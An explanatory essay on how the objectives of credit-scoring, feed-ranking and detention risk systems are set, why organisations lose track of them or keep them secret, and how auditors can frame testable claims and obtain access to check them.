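# Opaque objectives in large algorithmic systems and how to audit them

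## What an algorithmic system's objective is and where it is set

An algorithmic system is software that scores, ranks or sorts people, posts or cases so that an organisation can act on the result. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, social media companies to choose which posts a person sees, and immigration agencies to decide whom to detain. Each system has an objective, which is a quantity that it predicts, maximises or minimises. The people affected rarely know what that quantity is, regulators often don't know either, and sometimes even the organisation running the system isn't sure.

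The word "objective" can mean three things. The *stated purpose* is what an organisation tells customers, the public or a court the system is for. The *specified objective* is what engineers built the system to predict, maximise or minimise. The *effective objective* is the goal that best explains what the system does in use, whether or not anyone chose it.

In its *Product Overview*, the credit bureau Equifax markets the FICO Risk Score, a credit score, to lenders with the stated purpose of reducing losses and increasing revenue. The score has a narrower specified objective, which is to predict how likely a consumer is to fall more than 90 days behind on payments in the next 24 months. Its effective objective depends on how a lender uses the score. For a lender that seeks customers who pay late but do pay, it may be fee income.

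*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) gives the stated purpose of LinkedIn's feed as access to ideas, learning and inspiration. The specified objective is a weighted mix of predicted actions, including likes, comments, shares and "long dwell", which means staying on a post past a set length of time. An outsider would have to infer the effective objective from the feeds that members get, and it could be to keep them scrolling or to promote posts that start arguments.

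The stated purpose of a detention risk tool is typically to detain only people who would otherwise abscond or endanger the public. Its specified objective might be a points total for past convictions and missed hearings, with a cut-off below which the tool recommends release. If an agency rewrites the rules so that almost nobody falls below the cut-off, the effective objective is to detain nearly everyone, and the score only documents those detentions.

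A gap between the three does not prove bad faith. Qualities like "inspiration" or "danger to the public" cannot be recorded directly as data, so somebody has to choose a measurable substitute, and most objectives begin with that choice.

### Where people set the objective

A model's target variable is the measurable outcome it learns to predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how practitioners arrive at one. A business has a loose aim that depends on a quality nobody has measured well, so practitioners look for a proxy. An employer may want personable sales staff, find that hard to measure, and settle for the applicants with the highest predicted sales. Lenders similarly turn "creditworthiness" into the probability of a missed loan payment, an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023). The credit industry is unusually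 open about this step and has a term for the result, the "performance definition", which VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* explains as a model's stated design objective.

The training loss is the penalty for a model's errors during training, and the choice of loss can change the objective even when the target variable stays the same. Suppose engineers want to predict how many seconds a viewer will spend on a post. Of ten viewers, nine leave the first post after 2 seconds and one stays for 200, while all ten spend 10 seconds on the second post. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average, which is 21.8 seconds for the first post and 10 for the second, so it ranks the first post higher. A model that minimises absolute error predicts the median, which is 2 seconds for the first post and 10 for the second, so it ranks the second post higher. This seemingly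 technical choice therefore determines whether the feed serves the one viewer who stayed for 200 seconds or the other nine.

Most large feeds predict several actions at once, and then somebody has to decide how much each one is worth. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × P(action))

X's For You feed scores a post by predicting the probability that the viewer will take each of fifteen actions, multiplying each probability by a weight, and adding the results. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. X (2026) publishes this formula in the notes to its released code. Instagram's feed is also built on a weighted sum, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a "value model" in *Baseline and Incremental*, though the live version also multiplies some groups of terms together.

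The weights can determine which post a feed shows first. In an invented example, two posts are candidates for the top spot, and the system predicts only likes and replies.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with replies weighted 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

With equal weights, A leads by 0.11 to 0.07. With replies weighted 20, B leads by 0.64 to 0.30. The order flips once a reply counts for more than three likes. The predictions are the same in both columns, so no model has been retrained and any accuracy test would give the same result, but the objective has changed from something like approval to something like conversation. Only the ratio between the weights matters, since doubling both leaves the order unchanged, so a weight of 20 for replies can't be interpreted without the weight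 for likes. Real ratios can be large. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) takes weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like from X's published ranker.

Even a known weight can affect viewers differently. Chen and colleagues, who work at Meta, found that Instagram's prediction of a like had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post, and the like term makes up a larger part of every score for someone who likes nearly everything. Their remedy was to keep the original term and add a separately weighted one for how far a post exceeds a baseline, such as the viewer's usual rate. Because the value model is a formula, adding a term is a configuration change, which engineers can ship in hours and reverse just as quickly. The feed also has more than one value model, so "the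 objective of the Instagram feed" is a simplification. In late-stage ranking, one model fills the top of a session and another orders most of what follows.

A threshold turns a prediction into a decision, and choosing one implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. For example, an agency might detain anyone whose predicted chance of absconding is above 10 per cent. Among people exactly at that line, nine would turn up for each one who would not. The agency is therefore acting as if one absconder were as bad as nine needless detentions, even if nobody there has ever said so. A lender's cut-off implies the same kind of judgement. However, the odds of repayment at a given score shift over time, which is why FICO describes its score as a ranking of borrowers and explicitly not as a fixed estimate of risk. A lender that keeps the same cut-off can therefore end up taking more risk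 than it meant to.

Filters remove posts outright, regardless of the ranking weights. X drops posts that are too old, already seen or from muted accounts before scoring, and removes spam and violent material afterwards. The ranker can also only score posts that an earlier stage has gathered. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts this pool at about 1,700 posts. Constraints are gentler than filters. For example, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that one account cannot fill the screen, a goal that none of the fifteen predicted actions represents.

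The last setting is the business metric used to decide which version of the system goes live. It may be the most important setting, and a reader of the code could miss it. Meta's engineers tune Instagram's weights against a few "north-star" metrics, using an automated search that tries out settings on live traffic, and they test each new term in a randomised experiment. For five of the six terms that Chen and colleagues studied, the main yardstick was sessions, meaning separate visits to the app. Sessions are not a term in the formula, which scores likes, shares and seconds, but the company chooses between versions of the formula mainly by whether they bring people back.

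Even that account is slightly too simple. Meta approved one of the six terms because it raised a measure of interest in recommended posts by 0.63 per cent, although it cut time spent on the feed by 0.118 per cent. It approved another that left sessions flat but shifted the mix of posts towards photos and shorter content. These launches count against the claim that Instagram simply maximises time spent or sessions. The weights also may not improve the metric they are meant to serve. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), platforms often want the weights that would maximise long-term retention, but estimating them is a hard statistical problem with no agreed method.

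The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that weights also change often. The file of weights that Twitter (now X) published had already changed once when the institute wrote about it.

### What hides an objective

*The Black Box Society*, a 2015 book by the law professor Frank Pasquale, gave the debate about hidden algorithms its present shape. Pasquale argued that firms in reputation (which includes credit scoring), search and finance collect ever more data about individuals while keeping their own methods secret, and he compared this to a one-way mirror. He mainly blamed secrecy, and almost as much the law's protection of trade secrets.

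Deliberate secrecy by companies or states is one of three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished in her 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third is complexity. A machine-learning model may combine so many inputs in such intricate ways that even its builders, with full access to it, cannot follow how it reached a result.

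Of these three obstacles to finding out an objective, secrecy is by far the most serious, because a company that withholds its target variable and weights withholds the specified objective itself. But a company can also keep only the workings secret. Credit scoring companies, for example, guard their formulas closely but publish the outcome that their scores predict. X has done something closer to the reverse. The notes to its code describe every stage of the pipeline and show whether the weights are positive or negative, but don't give their sizes.

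People without technical training can understand a system's objective, and object to it, once somebody states it in plain language, such as "This system ranks patients by what they will cost next year." But people inside an organisation may never ask for that explanation. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) sketches a health-care team lead whose software is a "risk engine". Asked which variable it predicts, the team lead is puzzled and answers that it predicts risk. The developer's promotional material shows that it predicts total medical spending over one year.

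Complexity mostly hides how a system works. One of Burrell's examples was a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Its purpose is clear, although nobody can easily explain how it tells a 3 from an 8. Likewise, X's ranker relies on a large neural network whose inner workings no one could work out by inspection, but the rule that combines its predictions fits on one line. People choose target variables, weights and cut-offs, and they have to write them down somewhere. Complexity can, however, hide the effective objective, which is what the system favours in practice. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that full ranking systems commonly have hundreds of extra terms and adjustments that interact. Even someone who holds the complete specification may be unable to predict what such a system will favour without watching it run.

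"The algorithm is too complex to explain" is therefore a poor answer when someone asks what a system is set to achieve, though it may well be a true answer when they ask why one applicant scored 640 and another 655.

### What an objective audit examines

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against articulated expectations, with the aim of accountability. Independent assessors are separate from the team that engineered the system, though they may work for the same company. Auditors count as internal if they have a contract with the audited organisation, even if they come from an outside firm, and as external if they don't. The definition doesn't specify the expectations, but in an audit of a system's objective they are the system's stated purpose and the law. The auditor establishes the system's specified and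 effective objectives and compares them with both.

Most tests of algorithms don't check whether the objective is the right one. An accuracy test takes the target variable as given and measures how well the model predicts it. A typical bias test compares error rates or outcomes between groups. A system can pass both while pursuing the wrong objective. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a family of health care algorithms that pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithms predicted future costs as a proxy for future needs, and their cost predictions were accurate for Black and white patients alike, so they would have passed the standard checks. But Black patients who need care are less likely to get it, so they cost less, and at the same score they were in greater need than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that no basic check can reveal this kind of error,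 and that a person has to specify what the algorithm ought to predict and evaluate it against that.

More data of the same kind doesn't fix a distorted proxy. Passi and Barocas illustrate this with arrests, a common proxy for crime that misrepresents its true incidence along racial lines. If the test data have the same distorted labels as the training data, the model will appear to perform well, and the test results won't show where it goes wrong.

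Obermeyer and colleagues call the health-care problem a form of bias, and a bias audit that measured patients' actual health would have caught it, so the two kinds of audit overlap. They differ when an objective is open to challenge even though it treats every group alike. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks the reader to suppose that ProPublica had found no such gap. Courts would still be jailing people before trial for what they might do later, and equal error rates cannot settle the long-standing dispute over whether a state may do that.

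## Why organisations lose sight of their systems' objectives or keep them secret

When an organisation doesn't tell an auditor what its system is set to achieve, either nobody there knows or somebody knows and won't say. The two cases look much the same from outside because both produce vague answers and missing documents. An auditor can demand a document that the organisation is hiding, but if nobody ever wrote one, the auditor has to piece the objective together from code, old messages and the memories of staff.

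### How a car-finance firm's target changed

Passi and Barocas describe in unusual detail how an organisation can lose sight of a goal. For six months in 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, took part in its projects and conducted more than 50 interviews. The company owned a smaller firm, which they call CarCorp. It collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to car dealers.

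CarCorp wanted its dealers to keep buying leads, so a project manager proposed using data science to improve lead "quality". Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the potential customer's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and from there they settled on "financeability", or how likely the potential customer was to get finance for a car.

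Dealers had different approval processes, so one might finance a person another would turn away. The team planned to predict each dealer's decisions and send every lead to the dealer most likely to approve it. CarCorp processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, and the rest had little reason to start.

The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. US law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent. CarCorp had only a rough range, such as 476 to 525, for about 10 per cent of its leads. Some of these ranges came from the applicants and others from lending agencies. The team now planned to train a model on that 10 per cent and predict the range for everyone else.

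The ranges didn't match, because one supplier might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts found a shortcut. Market research, and to some extent word of mouth, suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so the target variable became whether a person's score was above 500.

That still left the many people in the 476 to 525 range, who could be on either side of the line. The models could sort them only slightly better than chance, and free tax data by postcode didn't help. The team considered paying for more data but couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. The project stopped two months later.

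If CarCorp had managed to launch this last version, an auditor who read only its specification would have found the target "credit score above 500" and might reasonably have concluded that the firm considered everyone below 500 a bad risk. But the team had chosen that target because it lacked the data for a better one. The specification wouldn't have mentioned that the firm's real aim was to keep its dealers, or that an earlier version would have treated many applicants differently. For example, the dealer-matching version would have sent an applicant with a score of 480 and a steady job to a local dealer who had often financed similar people. The final version would have dropped that applicant before any dealer saw their name.

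It isn't obvious which version was fairer. As Passi and Barocas point out, matching each lead to dealers' past decisions would have repeated any biases in them, while a cut-off might have pushed dealers to consider people they used to pass over. The staff never debated this, and missing data and cost shaped the target far more than anyone's view of what was right. By the end, a business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another and no longer mentioned lead quality.

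This was one project, and it never went live. Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others, though all at the same company.

### How data scientists choose a target

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, looked at more workplaces in less depth. They interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen target variables. Five criteria competed:

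- validity, or whether the target captures the thing that people care about
- predictive performance, or how accurately a model can predict it
- simplicity, or how easily staff can explain and maintain it
- portability, or whether it carries over to another school or hospital
- resource requirements, or what it costs to build and keep running

When criteria conflicted, interviewees often compromised on validity. Several had a firm minimum for predictive performance, and one used a cut-off of 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. None of them had an equivalent number for validity, and Guerdan and colleagues suspect that this is why they compromised on it. Validity can't be reduced to a single figure as accuracy can, because assessing it takes several kinds of evidence and some judgement.

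When a target fails on one of these criteria, data scientists may swap it for another. One interviewee set out to predict health complications from diabetes and began with heart disease. That proved hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was so closely related to the available test results that the model's accuracy may have meant little. The interviewee accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic. Anyone who saw only the finished model would see that it predicted "complications" well, but not that the team had chosen kidney function partly because it was easy to predict.

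Other interviewees copied their targets from others. One suggested predicting whether applicants to a university would earn a grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had done the same. If an auditor asks such a team why it chose 3.0, the answer is that other teams had used it. The original reason may be in another organisation's files, or may not be recorded anywhere.

A borrowed metric can also change what a system does without anyone intending it. A team building an essay-marking tool adopted the standard accuracy metric in its field, and the resulting model almost never gave the top mark. The team noticed because some students rewrote the same essay dozens of times trying to get a perfect score, and it then chose a different metric. The problem could easily have lasted longer in a system whose users can't see their scores.

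Colleagues' preferences can also influence the choice of measure. One data scientist combined several outcomes into a measure of student engagement, which they thought was more valid than any single outcome. Engineers and product managers distrusted the measure when it indicated that a new feature hadn't worked, so the data scientist went back to a single outcome they regarded as "hard data".

Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, and none of the interviewees worked on credit, social media or immigration. Still, the CarCorp team did much the same thing when it replaced dealers' decisions with credit scores, and Guerdan and colleagues classify that change as a swap.

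### How large organisations lose track

Responsibility becomes diffuse when many people each handle part of a job and nobody answers for the whole. At CarCorp, a manager set the goal, analysts supplied the cut-off and data scientists built the models. When the project failed, a data scientist blamed the data, while an analyst blamed the nature of the problem and wondered whether the business side had expected magic. None of them was responsible for checking whether a score above 500 still meant a good lead.

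CarCorp's project involved a handful of people. Instagram, by contrast, runs more than 1,000 models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025). They rank posts, comments and notifications, and suggest whom to tag in a photo. For each of these tasks, different models gather candidates, filter them and rank the rest. Meta's engineers admit that they couldn't keep up with the growth, and that product teams kept "separate sources of truth, if any" for the models they had in production. When a model misbehaved, the engineer on call had to find its owner and ask what it did and how important it was.

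Meta has since built a central registry that records each model's business function and importance. This is an improvement, but the registry was designed for engineers who need to fix problems quickly. One label, "ig_stories_tray_mtml", identifies a model that serves the main row of Instagram Stories and predicts several actions at once. An auditor would still have to find out which actions the model predicts and how much each one counts.

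Frequent experiments make the objective harder to follow. Meta reports that Instagram went from a few model launches a week to more than ten. Teams weigh each launch's benefit against its computing cost. Meta's engineers give the example that doubling the cost might be worthwhile for a 1 per cent rise in time spent on the app, but probably not for 0.05 per cent. Each decision can be sensible and still contribute to an overall result that nobody chose. Suppose that 100 launches each raise time spent by 0.1 per cent and also shift the feed very slightly towards posts that start arguments. Time spent rises by about 10.5 per cent, and the feed contains noticeably more of these posts, although the change in any single experiment was probably too small to detect.

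Companies care about the long run, but short experiments mostly measure immediate effects. A user who enjoys the arguments on a platform this month and quits in disgust next year counts as a success in this month's test. Companies don't decide everything by metrics, however. Chen and colleagues showed that Instagram has approved changes that reduced time spent.

An organisation that buys its model may never have known the objective. About 100 UK financial firms completed a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided just over half of the AI systems that mattered most to these firms. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these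 third-party systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. In the survey's 2024 edition, nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, which Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* links partly to the growth of bought-in systems.

These figures describe firms' understanding of AI in general, so they don't measure how many firms are unaware of their systems' objectives. A bank may know exactly what a credit score it buys predicts without knowing how the score works. The reverse also happens, as with the health-care team lead in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* who thought software predicting medical costs predicted "risk".

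The evidence on staff turnover is indirect. Before the registry existed, an Instagram model's purpose might be clear only to its owner, and Meta's engineers worried about depending on one person who might be unavailable. The problem is worse if the owner has resigned. Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, also point out that many systems have no record of how they were developed. Without one, later staff can't see which choices reflected the builders' values, or whether the builders had a different use in mind.

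Organisations can lose track of changes to settings in the same way. Engineers can alter Instagram's ranking formula within hours, so the reason for a change may exist only in a chat message or somebody's head. Meta doesn't report that anyone changed a ranking weight without a record, but it does say that some drops in recommendation quality went unnoticed because teams had no consistent way to measure how well their models were predicting. A small, deliberate change to a weight would probably be even easier to miss.

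### Trade secrets

Organisations that know their systems' objectives but keep them secret usually cite trade secrets or the risk that people will game the system. They may also fear lawsuits and bad press, but they are less likely to say so.

The argument for trade secrecy is that fewer firms would spend years developing a scoring system if rivals could copy it for free. This is a decent argument for protecting a formula or a dataset, but a much weaker one for protecting a target variable. FICO and VantageScore are competitors, yet both publish theirs. A rival who learns that a score predicts payments more than 90 days late still needs the credit records and the skill to build a good model.

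Ranking weights are a harder case, since companies tune them through long series of experiments. But the weights suit one company's models and users, so a rival would still have to tune its own. A competitor who obtained X's weights would still lack X's users. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg argue similarly about trade secrets in general in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*. When a firm already benefits from being first or having the largest network, they write, its claim to need secrecy to recover its investment may be "dubious or even pretextual".

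Trade secrets tend to last longer for decision systems than for ordinary products. Competitors can legally buy a product and take it apart, or invent the same thing independently, which normally limits how long a secret survives. But they can't buy a lender's scoring system and take it apart, and each applicant sees only one of its decisions. The case for secrecy is even weaker when a government commissions a system, because the contract can pay the developer's costs directly. Courts sometimes reject trade-secret claims, but an outsider may have to sue to test one.

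Cofone and Strandburg add that vendors often keep their tools secret from the organisations that use them as well as from the public. In that case the vendor knows the objective but won't disclose it, even to the customer. A bank that relies on its vendor's assurances may be telling an auditor the truth when it says it can't explain what the system is for.

### Legal and political exposure

Some objectives are legal but embarrassing. Passi and Barocas describe "financial-aid leveraging", in which US universities predict how large a discount it would take to attract each applicant. Instead of giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship that covers a year's full tuition, a university can offer $5,000 discounts to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so over four years the university collects an extra $240,000. Most people think that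 financial aid exists to help students who can't afford to attend, so a university that published this objective would have to explain why it gave aid to students who could. Passi and Barocas cite an article from ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, headlined *How Exactly Do Colleges Allocate Their Financial Aid? They Won't Say*.

Discrimination law gives firms another reason for caution. Passi and Barocas note that an employer may choose a target variable that puts one group at a disadvantage when a different target would have served the business just as well and done less harm. Writing a memo that compares the two targets is good engineering practice, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the memo as evidence against the firm. A firm might therefore prefer not to make the comparison, or not to write it down, and after a few years its staff may not know why they use the target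 they do.

Public agencies more often face political risks. A detention cut-off can imply that detaining nine people needlessly is acceptable if it prevents one person from absconding, and few officials would want to defend that ratio in public. Officials also have more to fear from releasing someone who commits a crime than from detaining someone needlessly, because the crime makes the news and the needless detention usually doesn't. Agencies can often cite security as a reason for secrecy as well. Companies also have reasons to fear publicity, as Facebook learned when a former employee leaked documents about its ranking changes.

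It is hard to prove that an organisation keeps quiet for these reasons, because it is unlikely to admit them. But the incentive is strong enough that Cofone and Strandburg advise scepticism about other justifications for secrecy, especially those given by government officials or by firms that could be liable under discrimination or consumer law.

### Would people game the system?

Officials and companies often argue that if people knew how a system made its decisions, they would change their behaviour to get a better result without deserving one. Tax cheats would learn how to avoid an audit, and bad borrowers would learn how to look like good ones. Cofone and Strandburg think that this justifies far less secrecy than its users claim. They argue that disclosure causes serious harm of this kind only if all of the following are true:

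1. The system relies on a proxy that is only loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change about themselves or their data.
3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

When a law school announces a minimum score on its admission test, applicants will study harder for the test. If this also makes them better law students, the school has lost nothing by announcing the rule. It has a problem only if the studying teaches them tricks that are useless after the exam.

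Secrecy is easier to justify in security screening than in credit scoring or immigration detention. Borrowers who learn that a credit score predicts whether they will fall more than 90 days behind can change that outcome only by paying on time, which is what the lender wants. Immigrants who learn that a risk tool counts past convictions and missed hearings can't undo a conviction, and those who attend their hearings to keep their score low are doing what the agency asks. But someone planning an attack who knew what pattern the screeners look for could avoid it.

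The gaming argument is strongest for feeds. If a company announces that one reply is worth 27 likes, people who want attention will write posts that provoke replies. This takes almost no effort, and ending a post with "Agree or disagree?" doesn't make it better. All four conditions hold. The company could choose a proxy that is harder to game, but that takes time.

Disclosing what a system counts may help people game it, but it also lets people the system has misjudged correct the mistake. Some criteria are already obvious. Borrowers don't need to see a formula to know that missed payments are bad for their credit.

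Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, makes the opposing case in *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, published in The Regulatory Review. Talbert separates "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, data and results, from "operational transparency", which shows the decision criteria to the people the system judges. Talbert supports the first but thinks the second is risky when people have strong incentives to beat the system, enough technical skill to work out what affects the result, and a gap to exploit between what the system measures and what it is meant to achieve. Credit scores and search engines both meet these conditions, and people can adapt to a published rule faster than an institution can rewrite it. As people came to understand credit scoring, an industry grew up to raise scores without making anyone a better borrower.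 Website owners similarly learned to rank higher in search results without making their sites more informative.

These examples are real but awkward for a defence of secrecy. Credit-scoring companies still guard their formulas and search engines don't publish their ranking code, yet the industries that help people game both have flourished. Secrecy seems to have slowed gaming down and made it a paid service, which favours people who can afford advice. Talbert's argument also mainly concerns inputs, thresholds and ranking rules, so it gives a lender or an agency little reason to hide the outcome that its model predicts.

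Both sides agree that people can game a system only when what it measures differs from its goal, and that somebody outside the organisation should see how the system works. They disagree mostly about who that should be. Talbert accepts that withholding details makes it harder for people to challenge decisions about them, and that regulators might fail to act on what they learn. Talbert therefore proposes stronger oversight through independent auditors who can inspect proprietary models, mandatory reports to regulators when results differ significantly between groups, and legal routes for individuals to contest decisions. Researchers could study the details in secure facilities like those the US Census Bureau runs for sensitive data.

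The case for publishing a target variable is strong, because people can do little with the information except behave as the organisation hopes or object to the goal. It makes more sense to share the exact weights in a feed first with auditors and researchers who are independent of the company and have the skill to interpret them.

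## Framing the audit question and getting access

An auditor has to start with a claim about the system that evidence could refute. Asking "What is this system for?" is too broad, because hardly any evidence could prove an answer wrong. If a company replies that its feed exists to connect people, almost any feed would fit. The auditor's claim determines how much of the system they need to see, and their access often depends on the law.

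### Claims that evidence can refute

An audit needs a claim, a defined scope and criteria for judging the evidence, according to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a paper on testing whether systems cope with distorted inputs. Scope is easy to get wrong. "YouTube's algorithm", for example, is too broad. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) count at least six YouTube features that recommend something, including the homepage, search and autoplay, and each is a separate product. "The video that plays next" would be specific enough.

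For a feed like X's, an auditor might start with the claim that replies raise a post's rank more than likes do. Bekavac and Mayer note that X's 2023 weights valued replies at 27 times the rate of likes, and at 150 times if the author of the original post engaged with the reply. Even with these weights, the claim is ambiguous, because it could refer to how much replies contribute to a post's score in total or to how much the score rises when a reply becomes more likely. If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, and the system gives a post a 6 per cent chance of a like and a 0.2 per cent chance of a reply, likes contribute 0.030 to the score and replies 0.027. But one extra percentage point on the chance of a like adds only 0.005, while one extra point on the chance of a reply adds 0.135. A better claim, which the file of weights could refute, would be that an extra point on the predicted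 chance of a reply adds more to a post's score than an extra point on the predicted chance of a like.

Even if a claim about what a system does is true, the auditor still needs a standard for judging that behavior. For the feed, the auditor could rely on users' own judgement, by showing them the posts that the reply weight moves up and the posts it moves down and asking which they would rather see.

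In an audit of credit decisions, the claim might be that among applicants with the same risk of default, a lender more often approves those likely to pay late fees. The claim is false if approval rates for these applicants don't vary with expected fees. Auditors could judge the lender against a legal duty, since EU consumer credit law requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest.

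For immigration detention, the claim might be that a risk tool recommends release more often for people with no convictions or missed hearings than for people with several of each. The standard for comparison is the agency's stated purpose of detaining only people who would abscond or endanger the public. If the tool recommends detaining 98 per cent of both groups, the claim is false and the stated purpose doesn't describe the system.

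The detention claim restates the agency's own account, while the credit claim expresses a suspicion about the lender. This difference affects who has to prove what. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical test that begins with a presumption. If auditors presume that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the organisation does best by handing over as little data as possible. If they presume that it doesn't comply, the organisation has a reason to hand over more.

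A New York City law, for example, requires yearly bias audits of hiring software. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify whether the auditor should start by presuming compliance or a violation. A significance test can reject a presumption but can't confirm it, so an auditor who presumes compliance and finds nothing wrong may have had too little data.

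### Levels of access

The five levels of access below differ in the kind of claim they can settle.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Decisions or feeds that real people received | Whether results fit the stated purpose | What caused the results |
| Structured queries | Responses to inputs that the auditor chooses | Whether changing one input changes the result | What the designers intended |
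| Documents and staff | Specifications, experiment reports, interviews | What people meant the system to do, and which alternatives they rejected | Whether the live system does it |
| Code and settings | Formulas, weights, filters, cut-offs | How the system turns predictions into scores or decisions | What the models predict for real people |
| Models and data | Trained models, training data, logs | What the models learned to predict, and how much each term counts in practice | Why people chose that target |

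An auditor can test the detention claim using only outputs, as long as the agency's log shows each recommendation alongside the person's record. Testing the credit claim usually requires individual data on default risk, expected fees and approvals. A specification that required the model to predict profit per customer would also be strong evidence, but the auditor would still need to check that the lender used the model that way.

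The feed claim is hard to settle from outside. An auditor may notice that posts with many replies rank high, but a high rank also brings in replies, so the pattern doesn't show which caused which. An auditor who can see the weights can settle the claim in seconds, provided they are the weights the live system uses.

Auditors call the first two levels black-box access. White-box access includes the system's internals, and grey-box access gives a partial view of them. Researchers don't use these terms entirely consistently. For example, Cen and Alur count source code as white-box, while other researchers group it with documents as "outside-the-box".

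The levels of access aren't cumulative either. A regulator may have many specifications but no way to query the system, while a researcher with a thousand test accounts may never have seen a specification. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that nobody sees everything, because internal teams have the deepest technical access but outsiders often notice behaviour that never comes up in controlled tests.

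Even an official investigator may have limited access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as a regulator who arrives after something has gone wrong and needs the model owner's cooperation to investigate further. The typical grey-box investigator is a company that uses another firm's model, such as a bank that buys credit scores from a vendor, so an auditor may have to approach the vendor as well.

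### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than a system's inputs and outputs. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. They can find a failure but can't show that none exists. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a post never appears in a test account's feed, for example, an outsider can't tell whether the ranker gave it a low score or a filter removed it. A developer who knows the test can also fix the system's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying problem.

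Much of the case for white-box access concerns large neural networks, where it helps auditors find abilities that developers have suppressed and construct inputs that make a model fail. These techniques are less useful for finding an objective. For example, the numbers in a trained credit model don't show whether a "1" in the training data meant that a borrower was 30 or 90 days late, but a page of documentation can.

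For an audit of a system's objectives, the stronger part of the argument is therefore about outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, code, training data and internal test results. Casper and colleagues point out that this material can show why developers chose one design over another, which makes it easier to hold them responsible.

Companies object that deeper access could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have dealt with this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely sign confidentiality agreements. Developers could let auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or invite them to work in a secure room on site.

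Cen and Alur, by contrast, argue that black-box access should be the minimum, because it is the weakest form of access that still yields evidence about the specific system in use. The same training procedure and data can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor who has both still can't prove what the live model does. Black-box tests are also cheaper, expose fewer trade secrets and still work after a company redesigns its model.

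However, they agree that outputs can't reveal developers' intent, which much of US law takes into account. They also give Facebook's feed as an example where deeper access might have helped. Around 2017, the feed counted emoji reactions five times as much as likes. Only in 2019 did the company's data scientists find that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the objective might have pushed the company to justify the weight or drop it.

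The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, since a company may recognise the auditor's test accounts and treat them differently. They list manipulation as an open problem themselves. But they are right that a specification is only evidence of what someone planned. An auditor needs both kinds of evidence to measure the gap between the specified objective, which is best shown by documents and settings, and the effective one, which is best shown by outputs.

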